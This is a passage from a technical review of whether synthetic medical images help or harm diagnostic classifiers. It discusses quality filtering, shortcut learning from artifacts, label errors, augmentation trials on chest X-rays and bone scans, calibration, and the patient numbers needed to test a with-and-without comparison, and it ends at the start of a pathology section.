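The third remedy was a quality filter, combined with 25% real data. It described each synthetic image by the 2,048 Inception features that FID uses, plus two simpler measures: how much pixel brightness varies, which captures contrast, and how many sharp edges the image contains, which captures anatomical boundaries. It then scored images by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features $x$ lie from the average $\mu$ of a reference set, relative to the usual spread $\Sigma$:

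$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, an image's distance is the number of standard deviations it lies from the mean. If the reference images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, an image that scores 9 has a distance of 2. The filter dropped the lowest-ranked quarter of synthetic images, which He and colleagues describe as redundant, low in information or degraded. Many of these were uniformly gray or showed no disease.

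At generation 4, the filtered mixture had a 40% better FID than an unfiltered mixture with the same share of real images, and nearly matched the unfiltered mixture with 50% real. The filter therefore roughly halved the share of real images needed to reach that FID, but this may not mean the data are more useful, because the filter and FID rely largely on the same features. Suppose three-quarters of the synthetic images average 5 on a feature, as real ones do, and the rest average 9, giving an overall mean of 6. Dropping the outlying quarter brings the mean back to 5, which improves FID without making any remaining image show disease more accurately.

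The text experiment by He and colleagues allows a more independent check. Their filter more than doubled the vocabulary of the generated reports, from 43 words to 93, but hardly changed how well the model predicted real reports. Perplexity, an error measure for which lower is better, went from 8.19 to 8.09. Raising the share of real data to 50% without a filter lowered perplexity to 6.81. For images, He and colleagues report no classifier trained on the filtered set, the test that would matter most to a developer.

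There is some reason to doubt that filtering would have worked well. The warning about typical-looking images in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* is based on results from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, that used fixed Inception features. A filter that drops images with no visible disease could also discard images of healthy patients, which a diagnostic model needs as much as images of sick ones.

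### When less realistic images trained better models

Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023), in *The Beauty or the Beast*, had earlier found a case in which the wrong generator got the better FID. Their data were chest X-rays of young children, with and without pneumonia, from one hospital in Guangzhou. Most of the healthy children's X-rays had a letter R in about the same place. A GAN copied the letter faithfully, while a latent diffusion model garbled it. The GAN's images had the better FID (9.85 against 25.68), and two human reviewers found them somewhat harder to identify as fake.

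Xing and colleagues trained a classifier on each synthetic set, then retrained only its last layer on half of the real training images. This shows whether the synthetic images taught the earlier layers anything useful. They compared each result with a classifier trained on real images, first with the letters left in and then with the letters cropped out:

| Source of the training images | Change in accuracy, letters left in | Change in accuracy, letters cropped out |
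|---|---|---|
| GAN (more realistic) | +1.8% | −13.3% |
| Diffusion model (less realistic) | −0.8% | −0.6% |

The GAN-trained classifier had evidently relied on the letter, which raised its accuracy on the original test set because the real test images had the same bias. The results for ordinary augmentation fit this explanation. That augmentation included flipping, which moves the letter, and it reduced accuracy by 5.1% when the letters were present but raised it by 6.4% once they were gone.

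The less realistic images did better here only because the more realistic generator reproduced a bias. On tissue images in the same study, the diffusion model had the better FID and also produced the more useful images.

In a larger study, *You Don't Have to Be Perfect to Be Amazing*, Xing, Felder and colleagues (2023) trained 16 classifiers to detect pleural effusion, 14 of them with added synthetic X-rays. They found no significant correlation between the usefulness of the synthetic images and their realism, variety or privacy. But with 14 sets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

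One GAN setting caused severe mode collapse, but its near-identical images still improved the detection of effusion. They exaggerated the whitening at the base of the lung, where the fluid collects. When Xing and colleagues reused the classifiers' features to diagnose pneumonia in children, low-variety images helped little. A set of images can therefore be good enough for one diagnosis and unfit for another, which is a problem for any gate that gives each set a single pass or fail.

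### Injected artifacts

Experiments with generators rarely isolate one flaw, because a poor generator usually has several. Researchers can isolate one by adding an artificial mark to real images and varying how closely it correlates with the disease. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) did this in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, using 2,914 chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumothorax. The mark was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place.

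They then measured the gap in sensitivity between diseased patients whose test images matched the trained association and those whose images did not. The gap is 0 if the mark makes no difference, and 1 if the model detects disease in every patient in the first group and none in the second.

| Strength of the link between mark and disease in training | Gap with faint noise | Gap with square, fixed place | Gap with square, random place |
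|---|---|---|---|
| No mark in training | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

The model used even an imperfect cue. At 75%, the noise more than tripled the gap. With a perfect link, the noise reduced AUROC on X-rays without any mark from 0.754 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing, while the square in a random place reduced it only to 0.704. On X-rays from another hospital, the noise reduced AUROC from 0.737 to 0.461.

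A generator fingerprint is more like the noise than the square because it can also spread faintly across the whole image. If a developer generates images only for the rare disease, the fingerprint will have a strong link to that disease, like the links in the bottom rows of the table. But the noise did not come from a generator, so a real fingerprint could be easier or harder to learn.

The dose at which harm begins also depends on the task, so these results do not support one safe threshold for all types of image. On skin-lesion photographs, noise in the test images disrupted even a model trained without it, giving a gap of 0.409. Training with a 75% or 85% link did not increase that gap, but a 95% link raised it to 0.959.

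Flipping and rotating the X-rays hardly helped against the noise. Boland and colleagues had more success by training a "teacher" network on clean images, equal to 20% of the original set, and then making the main network match the teacher's predictions at several layers. Even when the noise was perfectly linked to disease, AUROC on clean X-rays recovered to 0.741. A developer could use this method with synthetic data only if provenance records showed which images were real.

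*MIRROR* (2026) shows more simply that a network will learn an arbitrary cue as a sign of disease. Its training data were computer-drawn images resembling chest X-rays, with a visible blob for seven of the 14 disease labels and no cue for the others. On new images of the same kind, the mean AUROC was 0.917 for the seven labels with a blob and 0.533 for the rest. The developers intended the experiment as a check on their software, which passed.

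The origin of an image can act as a cue even without an added mark. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, worked with everyday photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on synthetic images alone, then replaced only the frogs with real photographs. On real test images, sensitivity for frogs, the share of frogs correctly identified, rose by 0.66 to 0.92. But the networks also called many other things frogs, so precision, the share of "frog" answers that were correct, fell by 0.42 to 0.69. Sensitivity fell for all nine other classes.

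Paxton and colleagues attribute this to a disturbed balance in training. A more specific explanation is that the networks had learned to classify any real photograph as a frog, much as Raja Babu and colleagues' network confused image origin with the view of the heart. When Paxton and colleagues spread the real photographs evenly over all ten classes, making 30–40% of the training images real was enough to match training on real images alone. They caution that this figure may not apply to medical images.

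### Wrong labels and a wrong mix of diseases

Some experiments inject label mismatch by changing the labels and leaving the images alone. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) used seven medical data sets to test ten existing training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. As a group, the methods performed substantially worse when many labels were wrong or when the errors came from real annotators.

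The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels in a set of tissue images were randomly changed at a rate of 50%. The best existing method in the comparison reached 58.0% accuracy, while a network ending in a quantum circuit reached 89.8%. Such a result is possible because the set has nine tissue types. If half the labels for a given type are wrong but spread evenly over the other eight types, each wrong label applies to only about 6% of that type's images, while the correct label applies to 50%.

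A generator's errors are likely to cluster in the findings it draws badly. Ma and colleagues imitated such errors by training a network on correct labels and using its predictions to choose a plausible wrong label for each image. Under this condition, the quantum network's developers no longer claimed that it outperformed other methods. They explain that such errors cluster in ambiguous cases and partly follow the real boundaries between classes, which makes them harder to distinguish from correct labels. Tests with random label changes therefore probably understate the harm from an equal number of generator errors.

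Synthetic images with correct labels can still mislead a model if diseases appear in unrealistic combinations. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generator that edits real chest X-rays to add a chosen disease. Existing diagnostic models had treated any abnormality as evidence for whichever disease they were meant to detect, and training on the edited images removed this shortcut. But every edited image was meant to show only one disease, and the new model acquired a slight tendency to treat other abnormalities as evidence against the target disease. Checking the images one by one would not have revealed this flaw. Performance on new data still improved overall.

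### How much synthetic data is too much

Other researchers have varied the share of synthetic images in the training set, using a single round of generation. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), accuracy in grading embryos declined significantly in every model once synthetic images replaced more than 60% of the real ones. *T-SYNTH* (2025) reports no average loss in detecting breast lesions when physics-simulated images replaced nearly 60% of an 800-image training set. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, performance on real leukemia patients stayed stable as the synthetic share rose to 100%. By contrast, *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) found a significant loss on one data set even when the training set still included real images.

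These limits are specific to the generator and task. A gate that capped the synthetic share at 60% would have been stricter than necessary for the bone marrow images and too lenient for the chest CT scans.

### Closed loops and real pipelines

He and colleagues changed only the training data from one generation to the next, so their experiment is good evidence that retraining on synthetic images caused the decline. It can't show how often this happens outside a laboratory. A closed loop occurs only if each developer trains on the previous generator's output, has no labels to control the mix, and adds no new real scans. He and colleagues acknowledge that they accelerated the process and that contamination in practice may be more gradual.

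Generated text is a more plausible source of contamination than generated images. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work in 2024, and their examples are tools that draft notes and reports. These drafts routinely enter patient records. A generated X-ray would enter an archive only if someone filed it as a patient's scan or merged it into a shared data set without labeling it as generated.

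According to the review *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, the risk of collapse usually arises after more than three rounds of training on generated images. In the experiment by He and colleagues, FID had already doubled by generation 2, but their generator was small and received no real data after the start. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes a more realistic loop, in which every round includes some fresh real data. Applying such an analysis to a hospital archive requires knowing what share of its images is synthetic, which the experiments on collapse do not measure.

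There is also little evidence on the artifacts developers are most likely to see. Deshpande and colleagues detected deformed breasts in synthetic mammograms but did not study their clinical impact. A contamination experiment could add the deformed images to a training set of real mammograms at 1%, 5% and 20%, with undistorted synthetic images as the control, and measure how many cancers the downstream model misses.

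## Augmentation trials in radiology

Augmentation trials measure whether adding synthetic images to real training data makes a diagnostic model better or worse. They use the images a developer would use, whereas contamination experiments start from a known flaw. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review in JMIR AI, covered 160 peer-reviewed studies from January 2020 to September 2025. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised AUROC by a median of 4.0% and Dice overlap by 1.2%. Training on synthetic images alone lowered Dice by a median of 10.2%.

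These are relative changes, so a 4.0% gain raises an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.832, and a 10.2% loss lowers a Dice score from 0.80 to 0.718. Augmentation also raised sensitivity by a median of 5.3%, specificity by 1.5% and precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, by 7.8%. The precision gain adds little independent evidence, because gains in sensitivity and specificity raise precision. If 100 of 1,000 people are ill and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, raising those two by the median amounts lifts its precision from 47% to 52%.

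### How far to trust the medians

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues rated only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) as having a low risk of bias. Statistical reporting was the weakest area, with 16% of studies rated as low concern. More than 80% omitted the sample size, a measure of variance, or both, so the reviewers could not weight trials by size. As a result, a comparison on 50 patients counts as much as one on 50,000. A study that tested several tasks or models also counts several times. The ratings themselves are uncertain, because before the two raters discussed their disagreements, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

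Publication bias could account for much of the AUROC gain. The review excluded preprints and conference abstracts, and a trial in which synthetic images made no difference is harder to publish in a journal. If synthetic images never made a difference, the measured AUROC would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.045 for a test set of 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients. If journals then published only the trials that showed a gain, the median published gain would be about 0.03, or 3.8% of an AUROC of 0.80. Journals are not that selective, and many test sets are larger. But the usual check for publication bias, which compares imprecise studies with precise ones, requires variances that most of these studies did not report.

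Weak baselines also inflate the apparent benefit of synthetic images. Several studies in the review had no clearly matched model trained on real data alone. Even a matched baseline can be weak if the developers spent their effort on the synthetic version. In Moreno-Tagle, Olveres and Escalante-Ramírez (2024), *Synthetic versus real*, the best model trained on both kinds of image reached 87% accuracy on real images from a radiologist. A simpler network trained only on real images reached 93%, because it benefited more from elaborate training methods. The six-point gap is larger than most of the gains in the review, but it doesn't measure the harm from synthetic images because the two networks had different designs.

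The reviewers also questioned whether the data used to train generators was kept separate from the data used for validation. If a generator trains on scans that later appear in the test set, its images carry information about the test patients into the training set, and part of the measured gain comes from leakage.

All three problems inflate gains, so 4.0% probably overstates the typical benefit. The reported loss from synthetic-only training is more reliable because researchers have little reason to exaggerate it. Both figures mostly describe older generators, since 74% of the studies used GANs and 18% used diffusion models.

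### Same hospital, other hospitals, synthetic patients

The most informative single trial is the one by Moroianu and colleagues, who added up to 565,000 X-rays from RoentGen-v2 to about 66,000 real ones from a Boston hospital. They tested the resulting classifiers on held-out patients from that hospital and on four outside collections. The AUROCs at the largest dose of synthetic data were:

| Test set | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic only | Synthetic first, then real |
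|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.683 |

Adding half a million synthetic images to the training data made no significant difference at the training hospital (0.770 against 0.772, p = 0.67). The same model gained 0.030 to 0.035 on three of the four outside collections and nothing on the fourth, VinDr. The external gains leveled off at around 300,000 synthetic images, or about five for every real one.

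The order of training mattered more than the amount of synthetic data. When Moroianu and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic images first and then on real ones, it outperformed the real-only model on all five test sets. Mean AUROC across the five was 0.699 with real images only, 0.718 with real and synthetic images mixed, and 0.744 with synthetic pretraining. Pretraining was significantly better than mixing on every test set except CheXpert, where the two were nearly equal. Li and Zou's analysis also favors this order, because training ends with the real images.

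Why the synthetic images helped is less clear. The generator was trained on X-rays from the same hospital, so it added no new patients. But it was also trained on the written report summaries, while the classifiers were trained only on disease labels, and its output was balanced by sex and race. The comparison also had no arm pretrained on real X-rays from elsewhere. The real-only model started from a network trained on everyday photographs, so part of the gain may come from pretraining on chest X-rays of any kind.

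Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report a more uniform success. They fine-tuned a general image generator on CheXpert, produced about 84,000 synthetic X-rays, and trained seven diagnostic models with and without them. They describe typical AUROC gains of 2–4%, but one of their four test sets consisted of synthetic X-rays from the same generator. Averaging the gains over the seven models, separately for each test set, shows how much that matters:

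| Test set | Mean AUROC gain from adding synthetic images |
|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.028 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.032 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.041 |
| Synthetic | 0.089 |

The largest increase, from 0.783 to 0.902, was on the synthetic set. On MIMIC-CXR, which contains real patients' X-rays, the same model went from 0.813 to 0.821, and only this result is evidence of how it performs on patients.

The gains on real X-rays are still respectable, but all three real test sets came from collections that had also supplied training images, so the trial has no external test. Rehman and colleagues found improvement on every familiar collection, whereas the larger trial, by Moroianu and colleagues, found none there from mixing. Rehman and colleagues' models trained on synthetic images alone also generally beat models trained on all three real collections, even on real test images. That would be remarkable for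 a generator fine-tuned on one of those collections. The balanced disease labels in the synthetic set may have helped, but leakage could produce the same pattern. Until someone repeats the result on images from outside hospitals, it deserves less weight than the Boston trial.

### Results by patient group

Moroianu and colleagues also measured how evenly patient groups benefited. They grouped patients by sex and age, and where possible by sex and race, and calculated the gap between the highest and lowest group AUROC. With synthetic pretraining, the gap across sex and age groups narrowed from 0.114 to 0.085 on CheXpert and from 0.210 to 0.168 on NIH. It barely changed on the Boston test set and widened from 0.295 to 0.315 on PadChest. The uncertainty intervals overlap on NIH and PadChest, so neither change is certain.

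A second measure, the underdiagnosis rate, is the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels as having none. The gap between groups on this measure shrank on every collection, by 19.3% on average. On PadChest it fell from 0.603 to 0.490, which is still large, since the model missed disease 49 percentage points more often in one group than in another. The AUROC gap on PadChest grew, so a gate that required "improved fairness" would pass or fail the same model depending on the measure.

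At the Boston hospital, seven of eight groups defined by sex and race gained significantly from synthetic pretraining, all except Asian women. Asian patients had the fewest real training images, so the effects of having too few real patients would be expected to appear among them. The test set probably also had few Asian women, which would make a real gain easy to miss.

A model's average error can also stay the same while its predictions get worse for some people. Peng and colleagues trained a model to estimate body mass index (BMI) from ultrasounds of the carotid artery, then added 100 synthetic ultrasounds of people with a BMI between 17 and 25. With uncropped synthetic images, the mean error stayed at 1.852 BMI units, but it fell from 1.910 to 1.754 for people with a BMI of 25 or less and rose from 1.790 to 1.957 for everyone else. With cropped images, the error fell for both groups.

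Peng and colleagues' age model gives better evidence for targeted augmentation. Adding 120 synthetic ultrasounds for each of two age groups raised AUROC from 0.748 to 0.777 at ages 40–44 and from 0.790 to 0.814 at ages 60–75. However, the real test patients came from the same cohort as the training patients, and the intervals before and after augmentation overlap. Peng and colleagues also ran models trained with and without synthetic images on 633 people from an outside cohort, but there they compared the models by their associations with BMI and blood glucose, not by AUROC.

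Rehman and colleagues report that the AUROC gap between men and women shrank from 0.030 to 0.003 as the synthetic share rose from zero to 100%, with similar drops for race and age. Their main fairness table is less useful because it compares two models trained with synthetic images to five models of different designs. One of those five, MedCLIP, had a larger gap between the sexes than one of the models trained with synthetic images (0.028 against 0.011), but it performed better for both sexes, with an average AUROC of 0.946 against 0.898. The smaller gap is therefore little reason to prefer the model trained with synthetic images.

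### Small real data sets

In theory, synthetic images help most where real images are fewest. The most striking example comes from bone scintigraphy, in which a camera records where a radioactive tracer collects in a patient's bones. Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, started with 181 real scans from a hospital in Brescia, of which only 11 suggested bone metastases. They added synthetic scans in seven amounts, from one to 100 per real scan, and tested the resulting models on Brescia's patients and on 7,472 scans from four other cohorts.

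A model trained on the 181 real scans alone was nearly useless at finding metastases, with AUROCs between 0.436 and 0.626. Adding an equal number of synthetic scans raised AUROC by 12 points on average, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.82). At 50 synthetic scans per real one, the average gain reached 33 points. The Brescia data included 68 scans positive for a second condition, cardiac amyloidosis, a protein deposit in the heart. The real-only model already scored 0.900 to 0.978 on this condition, and the best average gain from adding synthetic scans was 5 points.

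The 33-point gain came mostly from the Vienna data on which Haberl and colleagues had trained the generator. That data covered 9,170 patients, 1,055 of whom had scans suggesting metastases. Models trained only on synthetic scans did about as well as those trained on the mixture, and better on Brescia's own patients, so the 181 local real scans contributed almost nothing. The trial is best understood as a way to use what was learned from Vienna's scans in Brescia without sharing the scans themselves. It is unclear whether synthetic images are the best way to do this, since the Vienna team could have shared a trained classifier instead. Haberl and colleagues used such a classifier to discard synthetic scans with doubtful labels, but did not include it in their comparison.

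Among 2,446 later patients in Vienna, those whom the mixed-data model flagged for metastases died at 3.8 times the rate of the others. This is an unusually strong check because death does not depend on how a physician labeled the scan, and the result supports the claim that the model had learned something about disease. However, the generator had trained on earlier patients from the same hospital, so the result may not fully apply elsewhere.

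A similar caution applies to the Boston trial, where a model pretrained on synthetic data needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. The generator had trained on those 66,000 X-rays, so someone still had to collect them. A small hospital could benefit, though, by borrowing the finished generator.

Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, used 1%, 10% or all of the real data from several chest X-ray collections. They measured classification by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. For pneumonia, synthetic images raised F1 from 0.01 to about 0.15 with 1% of the real data, from 0.095 to 0.276 with 10%, and from 0.326 to 0.344 with all of it. The pattern was similar for multi-disease classification and for outlining collapsed lungs. None of the gains with the full real data was significant.

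The direction of the result fits the theory, but the baseline F1 of 0.01 is very low. In this collection, 6,012 of about 26,700 X-rays are labeled as pneumonia, so a model that flagged every patient would have an F1 of about 0.37, higher than any result in the trial. The low baseline suggests that the model almost never flagged pneumonia, as can happen when positive examples are scarce. Adding synthetic pneumonia images makes the model flag more patients, which raises F1 even if the model has learned nothing about how to recognize pneumonia. Lowering the threshold for flagging or giving more weight to the real positives might have worked equally well. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would have shown whether the model got better at recognizing pneumonia or only flagged more patients.

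The numbers are also uncertain. Each is an average of two training runs, and the significance tests are one-tailed, so they can detect only improvement. For one dataset of collapsed-lung images, the paper reports the Dice score for training on 1% of the data, with real images only, as 0.207 in one place and 0.022 in another.

At the smallest scale, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on 220 images from Nano Banana and compared them with classifiers trained on the same number of real ones. The classifiers trained on real images scored higher each time: 0.845 against 0.792 and 0.908 against 0.877 for pneumonia on two outside collections, and 0.749 against 0.711 for kidney stones on CT. None of the differences was significant, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of image work equally well, because the interval for the synthetic-trained kidney stone model runs from 0.600, which is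 barely useful, to 0.823, which is good. Peng and colleagues say they did not design the trial to show that synthetic images are as good as real ones.

### Refining, filtering and editing

Prakash and colleagues tried two ways of improving their synthetic images, which should increase the benefit if poor images limit it. The first used a proxy model, BiomedCLIP, which scores how well a medical image matches text. They kept the 10% of images that best matched the name of the disease and trained the generator further on those. On CheXpert, with 1% of the real data, F1 was 0.209 with no synthetic images, 0.289 with images from the original generator and 0.290 with images from the refined one.

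When Prakash and colleagues instead trained the classifier directly on the images that passed the proxy filter, F1 was only 0.258. Filtering had removed about 40% of the benefit. They attribute this to lost volume and variety, as one would expect from a rule that favors textbook examples. The result is awkward for a quality gate because the images that passed were the best ones by the filter's own measure.

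In the second attempt, four radiologists scored about 200 sets of four images from 0 to 5, and Prakash and colleagues adjusted the generator to favor the kind of image that scored higher. In pneumonia classification with 10% of the real data, F1 was 0.110 with real images only, 0.146 with unrefined synthetic images and 0.118 after the radiologists' feedback. Each setting had only two runs, so the drop after feedback could be noise. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.095 for what appears to be the same real-only baseline, a discrepancy about half as large as the drop. Expert preferences brought no visible gain over unrefined synthetic images, and the images radiologists prefer are not necessarily the ones a classifier learns most from.

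Simple repairs helped more. Peng and colleagues found that the watermarks and surplus field of view in Nano Banana's output had a large effect in one of their pneumonia tests, so they cut the lower 30% off every synthetic chest X-ray, trimmed the borders of eye photographs and ultrasounds, and erased the watermarks on CT images. They only had to know what a real image of each type contains and remove everything else, without judging whether the image looked realistic.

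An expert rated the plausibility of Peng and colleagues' synthetic CT scans without kidney stones at 4.92 out of 5, but those with stones at only 3.40, often because the stones were too round. When a generator draws one class less realistically than the other, a classifier can learn to tell them apart by the flaws in the images instead of by the stones. Peng and colleagues gave the expert's comments to Nano Banana as editing instructions for ten poor images, and the average rating of those images rose from 3.10 to 4.30. The edited scans looked better, but the ratings don't measure whether a classifier would learn more from them.

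Useful synthetic images do not always visibly match their labels. In the BMI experiment, the cropped synthetic ultrasounds reduced the model's mean error from 1.852 to 1.799. But an expert who compared pairs of these images picked the one with the higher intended BMI in only 18 of 50 cases, picked the wrong one in 16 and could not tell in 16. Either the images contained signs of BMI that the expert could not see, or the improvement had some other cause.

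*RoentMod* edits real X-rays to stop models from treating any abnormality as a sign of every disease. When its developers added a lung mass to clear X-rays, even the least affected of the existing models, Ark+, ranked the same patients 20 to 58 percentiles higher for the other diseases. They then trained a classifier on real X-rays from the NIH collection and edited copies, each meant to show one added disease.

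For all six diseases, the new classifier did better on NIH test images than a public model trained on the same collection. AUROC rose from 0.766 to 0.901 for edema (fluid in the lungs) and from 0.678 to 0.746 for pneumonia. The gains were mostly smaller on the Spanish PadChest collection, where AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.796 for edema and from 0.664 to 0.675 for pneumonia, but fell from 0.841 to 0.833 for lung masses.

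The public model had its own training recipe, so the gains can't be attributed to the edited images alone. Some of the NIH test images may also have been in the public model's training set, which would put the new classifier at a disadvantage. In the outside results, training on real images from more hospitals helped far more than making better use of images from one. Ark+, which trained on several real collections, scored 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest, against 0.675 for the classifier trained with edited images.

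The edits had side effects. Radiologists who checked them found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of images for most of the other requested diseases. If the training label named only the requested disease, up to half of those images gave the model a false negative label for an enlarged heart. The radiologists' check also served as a quality gate on the labels for each disease before training. The developers dropped emphysema and lung nodules from the study after the radiologists found them in only 76% and 70% of the images meant to show them.

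### Calibration

Few of these trials report whether the models' predicted risks matched actual disease rates, and the results of those that do are inconsistent. Rehman and colleagues measured the average difference between the two. In one of their models, adding synthetic images reduced this difference from 0.041 to 0.036 on CheXpert but raised it from 0.029 to 0.031 on MIMIC-CXR. The result was again best on the synthetic test set, where the difference fell from 0.033 to 0.012.

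In Peng and colleagues' trial, the classifier trained on synthetic images was better calibrated than the one trained on real images when tested on one collection of pneumonia X-rays, but worse on another. This may be because 73% of patients in the first collection had pneumonia, compared with 40% in the second, while both classifiers had trained on an even split. A model that tends to overstate risk, as the synthetic-trained ones generally did, will look well calibrated where most patients are ill. Neither result would be much of a guide to calibration in an emergency department where one patient in ten has pneumonia. A developer has to check calibration on patients with a realistic disease rate, and usually has to adjust the model's risk scores to fit them.

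### The with-and-without comparison as a gate

A developer can turn an augmentation trial into a quality gate by setting the comparison and the pass rule in advance. One model trains on the real data alone and another on the same real data plus the synthetic images. Everything else should match, including the network, the ordinary augmentation, the handling of rare classes and the effort spent on tuning. The developer trains each model several times, since results can differ between runs on identical data, and tests both on images of real patients from hospitals that supplied data to neither the classifier nor the generator.

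The trial report should cover sensitivity and specificity at the intended threshold, AUROC, calibration, and results for each patient group named beforehand. Under one possible pass rule, the augmented model must improve AUROC on the external test set and lose no more than two points of sensitivity at the same specificity in any named group. Requiring a gain makes sense because synthetic data adds risk without benefit if the model performs no better.

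A trial needs to test several doses because the best one is hard to predict. It was about five synthetic images per real one in the Boston trial and 50 to 100 in the bone scans. But testing many doses and reporting the best one inflates the result. If none of seven doses had any effect, at least one would still show a significant difference at the 5% level about 30% of the time, or somewhat less because the models share test patients. The developer should therefore choose the dose on a separate validation set and use the external test set once, for the chosen dose.

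None of the trials above includes every part of this comparison in its main results:

| Trial | Same real data with and without | Outside hospitals | Several doses | Patient groups | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroianu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rehman and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Haberl and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prakash and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
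| *RoentMod* | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues (age from ultrasound) | Yes | Partly (no AUROC) | Yes | Yes | No |

This gate is especially useful because nobody has to know what is wrong with the images. Label mismatch, a fingerprint or a skewed mix of patients will all show up as worse results on real patients if the harm is large enough to measure.

### How many patients the gate needs

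Meeting that condition requires a test set with many diseased patients. If a model detects 90% of diseased patients, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 of them in the test set, and about 2 with 1,000. Adding healthy patients does not narrow this margin. For a disease that affects 1% of those scanned, finding 1,000 cases takes 100,000 scans.

The gate depends on the difference between two models, which is harder to pin down if each is tested on different patients. Testing both on the same patients helps a great deal, because the patients whom both models catch, or both miss, no longer add any noise. Say the real-only model catches 90 of 100 cases and the augmented one catches 93. If they disagree on just five patients, four caught only by the augmented model and one only by the other, the margin on the three-point difference falls from 7.7 to 4.3 points:

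| Diseased patients in the test set | Margin for one model at 90% | Margin for the difference, separate patients | Margin for the difference, same patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |

Even the paired test cannot distinguish a gain of three percentage points from no gain with 100 cases, but it can do so comfortably with 1,000. Ruling out harm takes similar numbers. If the two models detect the same number of cases and disagree on 5% of them, the developer needs about 480 diseased patients to exclude a loss of more than two points, and about 1,900 to exclude a loss of more than one.

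These requirements apply separately to every patient group. A group making up 5% of a 1,000-case test set contributes 50 cases, and the margin of error for one model in that group is about 8 points. The developer therefore cannot verify a rule of "no more than two points lost in any group" for the groups that augmentation is usually meant to help. The developer can collect more test patients from those groups or admit that the question is open.

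Harm from synthetic images is hardest to detect in rare forms of a disease. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 diseased patients have an unusual tumor, and badly drawn synthetic images reduce the model's sensitivity for it from 90% to 50%. The model misses eight more patients, which lowers overall sensitivity by 0.8 points, well within the paired margin of 1.4. The model therefore passes the gate, even though it now misses half of these tumors.

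Developers with the least data are also the least able to test whether synthetic scans help. Brescia's 11 scans suggesting metastases would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for a single model at 90% sensitivity. Haberl and colleagues could measure the benefit of their synthetic scans only because four other cohorts supplied about 1,000 real positive scans in total, more than most hospitals that want synthetic data will have.

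## Augmentation trials in pathology

A single pathology slide can supply thousands of training images, so pathology lacks labels and patients more than it lacks images. A laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, stains them, and scans them. The usual stain is hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colors cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. A scan can contain billions of pixels, too many for an ordinary network to process at once, so developers cut it into small squares called patches. Most tissue image generators make patches, and most augmentation trials also measure the benefit on patches.

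### Labels that belong to the whole slide

A pathologist usually gives one diagnosis to a whole slide, and that diagnosis may be wrong for many of its patches. *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images* gives the example of a pancreatic cancer defined partly by its giant cells. Some patches from such a slide show only background or normal tissue, and others show the cancer without giant cells. If tumor covers 30% of a slide and a developer copies the label "tumor" to every patch, 70% of the patches have the wrong label. Label mismatch can therefore start in the real training data, because a generator trained on these patches learns to produce normal tissue when prompted for tumor.

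Other labels depend on detail within one cell. For example, two forms of the same white blood cell differ mainly in whether the nucleus is shaped like a horseshoe or divided into several lobes. Others depend on how tissue is arranged over a wide area. *SlideMix* (2026) notes that diagnostic regions are sparse and that the evidence spans several magnifications. A generator that draws each patch separately cannot keep that arrangement consistent across patches.

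### Hospital signatures

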